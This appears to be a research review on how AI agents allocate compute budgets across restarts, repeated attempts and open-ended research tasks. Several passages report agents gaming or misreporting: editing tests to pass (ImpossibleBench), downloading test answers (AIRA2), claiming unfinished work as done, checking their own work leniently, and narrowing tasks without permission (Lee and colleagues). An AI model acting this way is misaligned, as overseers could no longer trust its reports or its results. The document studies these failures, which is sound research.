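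The researchers then cut reasoning that contained a suspected mistake at different points and let the model continue from there. These are the percentages of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Where the researchers cut the reasoning | 4-billion model | 8-billion model | 20-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the suspected mistake | 13.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| At a later attempt to check or correct it | 9.5% | 10.4% | 6.7% |
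| At a random point | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

Removing the mistake helped all three models, but more than four-fifths of the continuations still failed. About 44% of the mistakes occurred in the first fifth of the reasoning, where cutting off the reasoning before the mistake is almost a complete restart.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to find such mistakes during an attempt and to estimate the chance of recovery without help. Their controller restarted from just before the mistake when this estimate was below 60%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 50.6% for the smallest model and from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8-billion model, but fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for the largest. The controller used 31% more tokens than the ordinary attempts.

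Restarting too readily lowered scores. On four of the benchmarks, the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 71.5% without restarts but 69.1% when the controller restarted at every suspected mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest that restarts help strong models less because these models' reasoning is often nearly right, so restarting discards useful work.

*Expanding LLM Reasoning* (Atri and Luo, 2026) seems to support the opposite policy of keeping almost everything. For 41 combinations of model and benchmark, Atri and Luo divided the model's reasoning into up to 12 parts and let the model continue from each boundary. A simple rule that restarted from the last one or two boundaries did about as well as a trained model that chose where to restart. In one combination, the simple rule beat voting among up to four complete answers by about five percentage points for the same amount of generated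 text. A second test was inconclusive.

The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues' cutting experiment used reasoning that contained a suspected mistake, while Atri and Luo also cut reasoning that had reached the right answer. Keeping most of the reasoning that led to a right answer usually preserves that answer. An agent with a verifier restarts only after a failure, so Chen and colleagues' cutting experiment is more relevant to it. Their controller's results are less relevant, because the controller doesn't have access to the right answer and can also cut reasoning that is right or nearly right.

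Atri and Luo also show that luck can make a restart point look better than it is. When they used the same eight continuations to choose the best restart points and to judge them, the chosen points beat random ones by 14.25 percentage points. When they used four continuations to choose and the other four to judge, the advantage fell to 4.25 percentage points.

### Restarting under a shared cap

Srinivasan and colleagues studied restarts that discard all earlier work, using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents on real software issues. They simulated a rule that let an agent work for 20,000 tokens, then stopped it if a monitor scored it below the median and substituted another recorded run on the same issue. The two runs shared a cap of 75,000 tokens, so the replacement counted as a success only if it resolved the issue within the remaining 55,000. The table compares this rule with uninterrupted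 runs and with restarting the same share of runs at random.

| Agent and model | Resolved without restarts | Resolved with restarts chosen by the monitor | Resolved with random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands with Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

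Uninterrupted runs did better than restarting in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, cap and restart rule, resolving at least as many issues and using no more tokens. Seven combinations were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the share of issues resolved by less than 0.01 percentage points but used more tokens.

The replacement has to explore the code again with fewer tokens left. Most runs are also far from finished when the monitor intervenes. With OpenHands and Qwen3-Coder, 93% of runs were still going after 30,000 tokens, but only 23% after 60,000. Few runs can succeed early, so by the hazard-rate test, restarting at 20,000 tokens is a bad choice. Under total caps of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, more than 90% of replacements needed more tokens than remained. These results are therefore weak evidence about restarting an agent that has worked for much longer than a typical successful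 run.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how much a partial attempt is worth in tokens. Two small models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, worked on 89 mathematics problems. Bulut cut off their reasoning at various points, gave each model 1,024 more tokens to continue, and compared the results with new attempts that had the same total number of tokens. For example, a 2,048-token attempt continued for 1,024 tokens was compared with a new attempt of 3,072 tokens.

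Continuing beat starting again in all nine comparisons for which Bulut had measured new attempts over the right range of lengths, by a median of 31 percentage points. This method favors the new attempts, because the tokens in the old one have already been used. However, the nine cases came from attempts that Bulut had selected because continuing them worked well, so they show the value of a good start rather than an average one.

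Continuing a partial attempt mostly saved tokens and rarely led to a solution that a new attempt couldn't reach. In 11 of 13 such cases, including these nine, new attempts of up to 8,192 tokens succeeded at least 75% of the time. Among all 178 model-problem pairs, Bulut found only one where a partial attempt had a large advantage that a moderately longer new attempt couldn't match.

### Finding an approach and carrying it out

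Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, explain why some models benefit from long attempts and others from new ones. Their theory splits a proof into finding a workable approach and carrying it out. An attempt consists of equal blocks of effort. In each block, an attempt without an approach has a probability α of finding one. The probability of then completing the proof within j blocks, counting the block in which the approach appears, is ε(j). The probability of success within K blocks is therefore

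s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) · ε(K − k + 1),

where k runs from 1 to K. Each term is the chance of finding an approach in block k and completing the proof in the blocks that remain.

Suppose that α is 10% and there are eight blocks to spend. The best way to divide them depends on how an approach becomes a proof:

| When the approach becomes a proof | One attempt of 8 blocks | Two of 4 | Four of 2 | Eight of 1 |
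|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the same block | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Always one block later | 52% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| In the same block half the time, otherwise never | 28% | 31% | 33% | 34% |

In the first row, the hazard rate is constant and the division makes no difference. In the second, short attempts often end just before they would have succeeded. The third row describes a thinking trap, in which half of all approaches look workable but never lead to a proof, and the model doesn't abandon them. New attempts then work better, especially when approaches are easy to find. If α were 50%, eight short attempts would succeed 90% of the time and one long attempt only 50%.

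Hasan and colleagues tested the theory on 57 olympiad problems with four models and blocks of 200,000 tokens. They estimated ε by giving each model a correct outline of at most 25 words. With the outline, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in one block and 168 in eight, so it gained little from the extra blocks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in one block and 153 in eight. For long attempts by Opus without an outline, the theory's predictions of the number solved were typically off by 2.9 out of 171, compared with 7.2 for a prediction that assumed a constant hazard rate.

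The researchers also used the theory to decide whether to continue an unfinished attempt for another block or start again. The table shows how many solutions each policy lost, on average, compared with making the better choice on every problem.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Choose using the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
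| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Most of these differences are only one or two solutions out of 171 attempts, so chance could explain them. The exception is Muse, for which continuing was much worse, probably partly because it often stopped too early. In 38 of its 171 long attempts, Muse ended the work after its own checks found no gap, although it had never produced a correct proof. GPT-5.5 never did this. Continuing can't help an attempt that has already ended, but in h1 the separate checker would reject the proof and start another round.

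Bulut's two models also responded differently to larger token budgets. Excluding problems that a model solved almost immediately, the share that Ministral could solve in a new attempt rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma's share stayed at 10–12%. Within this range, Ministral needs longer attempts, but when Gemma fails, trying another model is better than adding tokens.

### Difficult problems and unlucky attempts

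Restarts would be more useful if a monitor could detect an unlucky attempt early. Researchers often grade monitors by the probability that a random successful attempt gets a higher score than a random failed one, so guessing gives 50%. After 20,000 tokens, the monitor for OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder reached 61% across all issues, but about 50% when Srinivasan and colleagues compared only runs on the same issue. The monitor had learned to detect difficult issues but couldn't predict which runs on an issue would fail. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained a small language model on pairs of successful and failed runs on the same issue, but it did no better.

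Difficulty also explains why the monitor's restarts beat random ones in two of the four settings. With SWE-agent, the monitor's advantage was 1.98 percentage points, of which 1.75 came from which issues it chose and only 0.24 from which runs it chose within an issue. It mostly stopped runs on difficult issues, where few would have succeeded anyway, while random restarts also interrupted runs on easy issues. A filter could identify difficult issues from their descriptions without using 20,000 tokens on each.

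Monitors of mathematical reasoning can have the same flaw. Bulut trained one to predict success from a model's internal state after four tokens. It scored 85% across problems but 50% among attempts at the same problem. On the same data, a predictor that knew only how often other attempts at the problem had succeeded scored 98%. Taking the 85% as evidence that the monitor can judge individual attempts is the same mistake as taking a falling pooled hazard rate as a sign that individual attempts are getting stuck.

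The trap detector of Chen and colleagues scores above 70% after reading the first fifth of the reasoning, but that score comes from comparing attempts at different problems. In the detector's training data, the share of attempts with a trap rises from 53% on problems that three of the four models solved to 100% on problems that none solved. Part of the detector's score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem. This doesn't affect the cutting experiment, which compared different cuts in the same attempts.

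Waiting longer gives a monitor more information but leaves less computation to save by stopping a run. In runs by OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder, the score within issues rose to 56% after 60,000 tokens, but by then more than three-quarters of the runs had finished.

### Log failure per dollar

Asking a model for a complete answer many times is sometimes the cheapest way to solve a problem. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared three ways of spending up to $2 on each of 216 problems from the programming-contest website Codeforces. They asked a model for independent complete solutions, ran SWE-agent once with tools for testing and debugging, or ran SWE-agent three times with a third of the budget each time. Independent solutions solved the most problems at every level of spending. They also solved the most when Dong and Shigida counted model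 calls instead of dollars.

To compare methods with different costs, suppose that an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. A budget of C pays for C/c attempts, and the probability that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(C/c) = e^(−C·m), where m = −ln(1 − p)/c.

Dong and Shigida use m for a method's negative log failure likelihood per dollar. When the budget is large compared with the cost of an attempt, the method with the highest m has the best chance of success. For example, a single answer that costs $0.10 and is right 30% of the time has an m of 3.6, while an agent that costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time has an m of 1.6. The agent succeeds more often per attempt, but ten single answers also cost $1, and at least one is right 97% of the time.

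The log-failure measure can rank methods differently from the expected cost of a solution, which the best fixed cutoff for restarts minimises. Suppose method A costs $0.50 and succeeds half the time, while B costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who repeats A until it works pays $1.00 on average, compared with $1.11 for B. But someone with only $1 to spend has a 75% chance of success with A and a 90% chance with B. The log-failure measure ranks B higher, so it suits fixed budgets better than open-ended searches.

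The owner can also use the measure to choose how long an attempt should be, by calculating m for attempts of different lengths and spending the rest of the budget on new attempts of the length with the highest value. Shorter attempts are favoured when cost grows faster than the number of model calls. In a test on one Codeforces problem, SWE-agent's cost grew almost with the square of that number, because each call processed a longer transcript than the last.

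These results are compatible with h1's success with long attempts. A contest program fits in a single reply, so there is little intermediate work to keep, whereas a Lean proof can run to thousands of lines, and the compiler can check parts of it along the way. The Codeforces scoring also favours sampling. A set of independent answers succeeds if any one passes the website's judge, but SWE-agent must produce a passing program in one run, or in one of three. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

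The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt, so it applies to one problem at a time. Suppose one method always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the other half, while another has a 50% chance on each attempt at any problem. If both cost $1 per attempt, their average success rates give the same m of 0.69. After four attempts per problem, the first method has still solved only half, but the second has solved about 94%.

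Calculating m for a single problem requires several attempts, some of them successful. Moalla and colleagues made 16 attempts on each Erdős problem to draw their cost curves. If no agent has solved a problem, the owner has to estimate m from similar problems. Moalla and colleagues suggest letting the model decide how to divide effort between longer and repeated attempts, though they did not test this.

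## Open-ended research agents: how they spend their own budgets

Moalla and colleagues suggested that a model could decide how to divide its effort. Other researchers have let agents make that decision on research questions whose answers no program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two such questions, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. Experts rejected both resulting papers, and each agent spent less than half of its budget for model calls.

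### Two research projects

Each question came from a still-unpublished paper by human researchers, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The first project concerned personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can separate a persona into traits and control each one. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its predictions can get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has dropped, without access to the correct answers for the new data.

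Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. They had three budgets, which they could check at any time: $3,000 for model calls, credits for renting graphics processors (GPUs), and 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24. Because agents in trial runs had settled on an approach too early, Kirgis and colleagues barred the agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a separate model session that the main agent starts) judged the exploration sufficient.

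The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, and after five hours the agent dropped the other two. It had aimed to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but an early test found no such effect, so it began collecting evidence for a negative claim. An AI reviewer gave the draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the extra experiments the reviewer requested, and one of them overturned the paper's main claim. During the extension, it spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. By the end, it had used just over a third of its $3,000 budget.

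The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It then decided to argue that signals from inside the model offer no advantage for such an alarm, and it never changed course again, although more than 100 hours remained before the original deadline. It took the paper through ten rounds of AI review, each of which returned a "weak reject", and finished with 59% of its money unspent.

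The human experts gave the personas paper 2 and the TabPFN paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work. The agent had not shown that these signals were the only possible ones.

These are only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But the agents' own AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the experts, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

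### Money left over

Under the abandonment rule, an agent should stop with money left whenever the next attempt is worth less than it would cost. Stopping is harder to defend here because the researchers had encouraged the agents to use their remaining budgets, and the agents had no other project to save the money for. The TabPFN agent's last $1,770 would have paid for another $295 of work on each of its six approaches.

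That work could have been valuable, because the first tests were weak. According to Kirgis and colleagues, both agents rejected reasonable hypotheses after experiments on small datasets that could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose that each of six approaches has a 20% chance of being good, and that a bad approach fails its test 95% of the time. The value of the six failures then depends on how often a good approach would pass:

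| Chance that a good approach passes its test | Chance that a failed approach is good | Chance that at least one of six failed approaches is good |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 20% | 74% |
| 30% | 16% | 64% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 14% |

After six failures in weak tests, an agent should still think it more likely than not that it has thrown away a good idea. The order of the tests made this worse, because the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, rejected each in turn, and ended up with the least interesting one.

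Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, adding an outer loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and began testing a candidate on a larger scale only when little was left. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, which had most of the same faults. Opus had spent about $9 an hour on this project and GPT-5.6 Sol about $60, while an even pace over 144 hours would have been $21. An even pace isn't always best, but neither agent seems to have planned its use of money and time together.

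A larger experiment found similar behaviour in newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unexplored research directions, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote a paper on each direction. The agents had no time limit, but in early trials they often stopped before finishing, so the researchers relaunched them up to five times.

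None of the 135 papers passed, which required meeting every condition. Of these, 114 failed the honesty checks, often because they described work that the agent had not done. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 84% of the scientists' conditions for the papers' content, but it was also the judge, so its score may be too high.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, built a completion checker from its list of scheduled experiments. The checker reported that all 41 were complete, but four experiments in the original plan were missing from the list. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported this as a limitation instead of trying again. In 21, it replaced the task with a smaller one without permission.

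Longer runs did not produce better papers. GPT-5.6 Sol's median run took 2.9 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro's took 19.5, yet GPT-5.6 Sol met many more of the conditions. Even among runs by the same agent, length and quality were unrelated. But each agent decided when to stop, and its runs were on different problems, so these figures don't show what continuing a particular run would have done.

### Persisting with impossible tasks

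Agents also make the opposite mistake of failing to declare impossible tasks unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Ten were impossible. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. The models could declare a task unsolvable, but did so in only 32 of 360 episodes on the impossible tasks. On the solvable tasks, they wrongly did so once in 1,440 episodes.

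These were older models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The 32 detections also overstate how widely the models could recognise impossibility, because 13 came from a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. When the models acted step by step, about nine in ten of their failures on impossible tasks ended with an illegal move, usually long before they could waste a large budget.

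Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested newer models on tasks that need particular software tools. To make the tasks impossible, they removed the tools that three different models had all used in their successful runs. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checkers confirmed that about 95% of a sample were impossible. The researchers instructed each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

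GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate of the nine models. A small Qwen model had the highest rate, 73.9%. GPT-5.5 used an average of 1,300 tokens when it stopped correctly and 6,000 when it continued and failed. The other models used two to five times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped correctly.

Splitting the work between two models helped. One model planned the task and listed the abilities the task required, and another carried out the plan. The best pair continued on only 2.6% of the impossible tasks. The pair's success on possible tasks matters too, since a planner that always stopped would score 0%.

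Recognising a missing tool is much easier than recognising an unprovable conjecture, because the model can compare the list of tools it has been given with what the task needs. An agent working on an open research question has no such list, so even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that it knows when to abandon the question.

### Instructions never to give up

Telling an agent never to give up reduces early stopping, but it also makes the agent persist with impossible tasks. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the tasks are possible.

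Suppose that an agent wrongly stops on 10% of possible tasks and rightly stops on 75% of impossible ones. Stopping costs $1.30 and continuing costs $6, about the same ratio as for GPT-5.5, and the agent solves every possible task that it continues. If an instruction prevents it from ever stopping, the results for 100 tasks are:

| Possible tasks | Extra tasks solved | Extra cost | Cost per extra task solved |
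|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | $108 | $14 |
| 20 | 2 | $291 | $146 |
| 2 | 0.2 | $346 | $1,730 |

The instruction is well worth its cost on routine work but very expensive on a list of hard conjectures. This fits the results for h1, which had no way to give up and did well on problems that mostly turned out to be solvable. It also fits the second TabPFN run, where the outer loop made GPT-5.6 Sol spend all its money but didn't lead to a better paper. That comparison is rough, because the model changed as well as the loop.

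An agent that can't succeed and isn't allowed to stop may also cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench*, using programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass these tests only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. Leading models often did so, though some cheated much less when they could report the problem to a person.

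The personas and TabPFN agents had no such option, because the task required a paper. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had falsified results, but they think the requirement may have led the TabPFN agent to write its negative paper. A better instruction would let an agent stop work without claiming success. The agent could hand back the remaining money with a list of what it tried and how strong each test was, and its owner could decide whether to continue.

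### Sharing one budget among six problems

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents divide a budget among several problems. It used 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, and every contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard. The researchers first measured how much a model used without a limit, then gave it either 20% or 80% of that amount for the whole contest. One version limited tokens, and the other limited actions with software tools.

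They also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels. They used the success rates to calculate which division of the contest budget would have solved the most problems. This is a knapsack problem, in which each contest problem can receive one of several amounts and the total has to fit the budget. The table shows the average number of problems solved, out of six, across the three subjects in the version with tools.

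| Model | 20% budget: model's own division | 20% budget: best division | 80% budget: model's own division | 80% budget: best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

Each budget depends on the model's own habits, so the rows don't show which model is most efficient. The best division was also chosen in hindsight and, like Vampire's schedules, favours lucky measurements. But the gap is often more than one problem in six, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

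With the small budget, the most common reason models missed problems they could have solved was that they had spent too much on others. This explained 66% of such misses for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Hy-3. With the larger budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was stopping after partial progress.

The order of the problems also mattered, although it was random. Without tools and with the small budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the model's output, compared with an equal share of 17%. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first.

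Wang and colleagues required three of the models, with tools and the small budget, to try every problem once before trying any a second time. In programming, this rule raised DeepSeek's score from 2.6 to 4.1 and improved the other two models' scores as well. In abstract reasoning, it cut Hy-3's score from 1.2 to 0.5. The researchers suggest that a first attempt at a program is informative because the agent can run it and see whether it works, while a brief look at an abstract puzzle reveals little about whether more effort would help. Trying every problem once first is therefore good advice only when a short attempt is informative.

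### More workers or more hours

When a program can score each attempt, researchers can measure how best to divide a computing budget. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that builds prediction programs for online machine-learning competitions. The agent has several workers, each with its own GPU. Each worker takes one or two of the better programs from a shared pool of earlier ones, tries to improve or combine them, and returns the result to the pool.

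The researchers measured the agent's average percentile rank among human competitors in 30 competitions. With N workers running for t hours, it was close to

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1).

The logarithms are base 10. The fitted values with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro were α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. For eight workers and 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.81 and 1.60, so g is 2.81 and the predicted rank is 73.8, compared with a measured rank of 71.8.

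Workers and hours enter the formula in the same way, so for a fixed number of GPU-hours C = N·t, the best division makes γt equal to βN. This gives

N = √(γC/β).

With 24 GPU-hours, the formula recommends four workers for six hours each:

| Workers | Hours | Predicted percentile rank | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 12 | 60 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 61 | – |
| 8 | 3 | 60 | 60 |

The last three rows are close, so choosing slightly the wrong number of workers does little harm. When the budget doubles, the number of workers should grow only about 1.4 times, and the rest of the increase should go into longer runs.

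The best division also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β the same and found γ = 0.481. With that value, the formula gives fewer than half as many workers, or two instead of four for 24 GPU-hours.

Extra workers helped mainly because they could build on each other's results through the shared pool. When eight workers each started from scratch every time, their rank levelled off after about nine hours, at about the level eventually reached by a single worker that remembered its earlier programs. After 72 hours, eight workers with the shared pool had reached 76.0, compared with 65.2 for eight without it.

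### Budgeting without a verifier

A proof search ends when the verifier accepts a proof, but a research paper can always be improved, so its owner has to decide how much compute the next improvement is worth. AIRA2 gained 4.2 percentile points when eight workers ran for 72 hours instead of 24. That took 384 more GPU-hours, or about 91 per point, compared with fewer than three per point over the first 24 hours. An owner willing to spend at most 50 GPU-hours per point should have stopped before 72 hours. There is no comparable scale for a paper on personas, so neither the agent nor its owner can plot how its quality improves with compute.

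Signals of progress are also less reliable. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared the normal version of AIRA2, where a separate program scored the agents on data with hidden answers, with a version in which the agents measured their own results. Between 24 and 72 hours, the rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 with hidden scoring but slipped from 56.8 to 56.3 with self-measured results. The extra two days didn't help when the agent had no reliable way to compare programs. They also describe an agent whose scoring code had a bug that made it always report a perfect result. A search that relied on this score would have kept the faulty program as its best one permanently.

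Good judgement can partly make up for a misleading signal. In a competition on molecular properties, AIRA2 added a second training goal and its score fell. According to the log, training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and the model was still improving when it stopped. AIRA2 concluded that the test had been too short, trained a larger model for longer, and reached a bronze-medal score. Later changes raised it to gold. The TabPFN agent could have questioned its failed experiments in the same way.

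An independent score isn't reliable if the agent can find the answers. On a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded results on 11. After reading its code, the researchers accepted only six of those 11 results as clean. On one task, AIRA2 had downloaded the test answers and looked them up.

An agent can also change the question it is working on. Researchers often replace a question that proves too hard or badly posed, so forbidding this would prevent good work. But an agent allowed to change the question freely can always finish within budget by choosing an easier one. The TabPFN agent was asked to build an alarm and instead argued that a certain kind of alarm has no advantage. In a proof search, the verifier would have rejected such a substitution. Without a verifier, the owner has to approve each change of question, and the old question should stay on record as unanswered.

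### Staged funding, competing proposals and review points

Research funders dealt with these problems long before AI. One way was to pay in stages and review the work before each new payment. Suppose a project costs $3,000 and has a 20% chance of being good. The funder pays $500 for a pilot study, and pays the other $2,500 only if a reviewer approves the results.

| Reviewer | Approves good projects | Approves bad projects | Average cost per good result |
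|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | $15,000 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 30% | $9,375 |
| Guesses | 40% | 40% | $18,750 |

A fairly good reviewer saves more than a third of the money, but one that guesses makes the process more expensive than having no review. Current AI reviewers may not be good enough. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft. They were right to reject these papers, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good papers to test whether the reviewers would accept one. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The owner should therefore choose the reviewer before the work begins and test it on papers of known quality.

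Staged payments would at least have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from spending all its money in two days, but they would not have helped the Opus agents, which spent too little.

Competing proposals are a better remedy for settling on one approach too early. The owner could start several agents that can't see each other's work, have each develop a different approach, and compare the results before spending more. The Opus agents could have done this themselves by starting subagents without telling them about the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The human authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and close to their own, so the agents had ideas but needed to test them fairly. Each competing approach should therefore have enough money for an experiment that would probably succeed if the idea were good, even if this means funding three approaches instead of six. A reviewer still needs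 good judgement to pick the winner.

Preset review points use fewer resources, but an agent can satisfy them without doing the work. The 48-hour rule restricted only the writing of the paper, and a subagent could waive it, so it didn't prevent the personas agent from ending its exploration after five hours. A stronger rule would require specific work by hour 48, such as testing three approaches on real data, and leave the decision to someone outside the run.

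Lee and colleagues show that scientists can write such conditions in advance even for exploratory work. In one project, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, a task with no single score to maximise. The conditions made the papers easier to judge, but the agents often didn't meet them, even though they had read them all before starting. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account may miss such gaps, which is one reason to use outside metering and spot checks.

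An agent can also use review points to decide when to go back. The TabPFN agent revised the same paper through ten weak rejects. A rule could have required it to spend the next $300 on a different approach after two rejections for the same reason. It had enough money left to do that five times.

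## OpenAI's 4,000 mathematics problems: what an overseer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but checking how OpenAI used its computing budget is much harder because most of the model's attempts produced nothing to publish. Any *overseer*, a person or organisation that has to judge how an agent used its budget, faces the same difficulty.

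### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% (about 100) as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried and produced some result on about 9%.

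The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. One exception is a theorem about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, which limits how irregularly primes can be spaced. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more than three hours.

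About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. This match is sometimes easy to check. For example, the statement of the zeta theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's library, so it leaves little room for error. Human readers have to check the results that lack a complete Lean proof. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes the repository's warning that some of these "could have issues".

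OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, and 14 more had needed repairs by 10 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A single mistake can spread like this because many of the papers build on each other. For example, one paper uses two other new results from the release to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

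### What the figures show about effort

The number of problems tried is valuable because it puts the successes in proportion. But the average of three hours covers only results, so it doesn't show how much computing the other 3,600 or so problems used. The cost per result depends heavily on that amount:

| Average computing on each problem without a result | Total for all 4,000 problems | Total per problem with a result |
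|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,900 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 hours | 12,000 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 hours | 88,000 hours | 237 hours |

These rows also describe different ways of working. If the model stopped after 30 minutes on most problems, it may have abandoned many it could have solved. If it worked for 24 hours on each, more time would probably have produced few extra solutions, since the problems it solved took only three hours on average.

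The number of attempts per problem also matters. A result from one prompt to one agent could still be the only success among many attempts, and the three-hour average may leave out the failed ones.

The time spent on each success may also have varied widely. At an average of three hours each, 372 results took 1,116 hours in total. If one of them took 1,000 hours, the other 371 averaged about 19 minutes.

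Leech and colleagues note that the October success rate of 9% is well below the 45% in an earlier announcement. The later problems may have been harder, or the earlier list may have left out more failures. An overseer can't tell which without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems.

### Announced successes and missing failures

The mathematician Terence Tao raised this problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his complaint about the evidence for AI's mathematical ability: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also pointed out that AI developers often don't report the number of attempts or the computing cost, and that it is unclear how much people helped the model.

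For example, on 1 August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If there were 190, the average cost per solution, including the failures, was up to $40,000. The release included Lean proofs of all ten results, but these would be equally valid however many other problems went unsolved.

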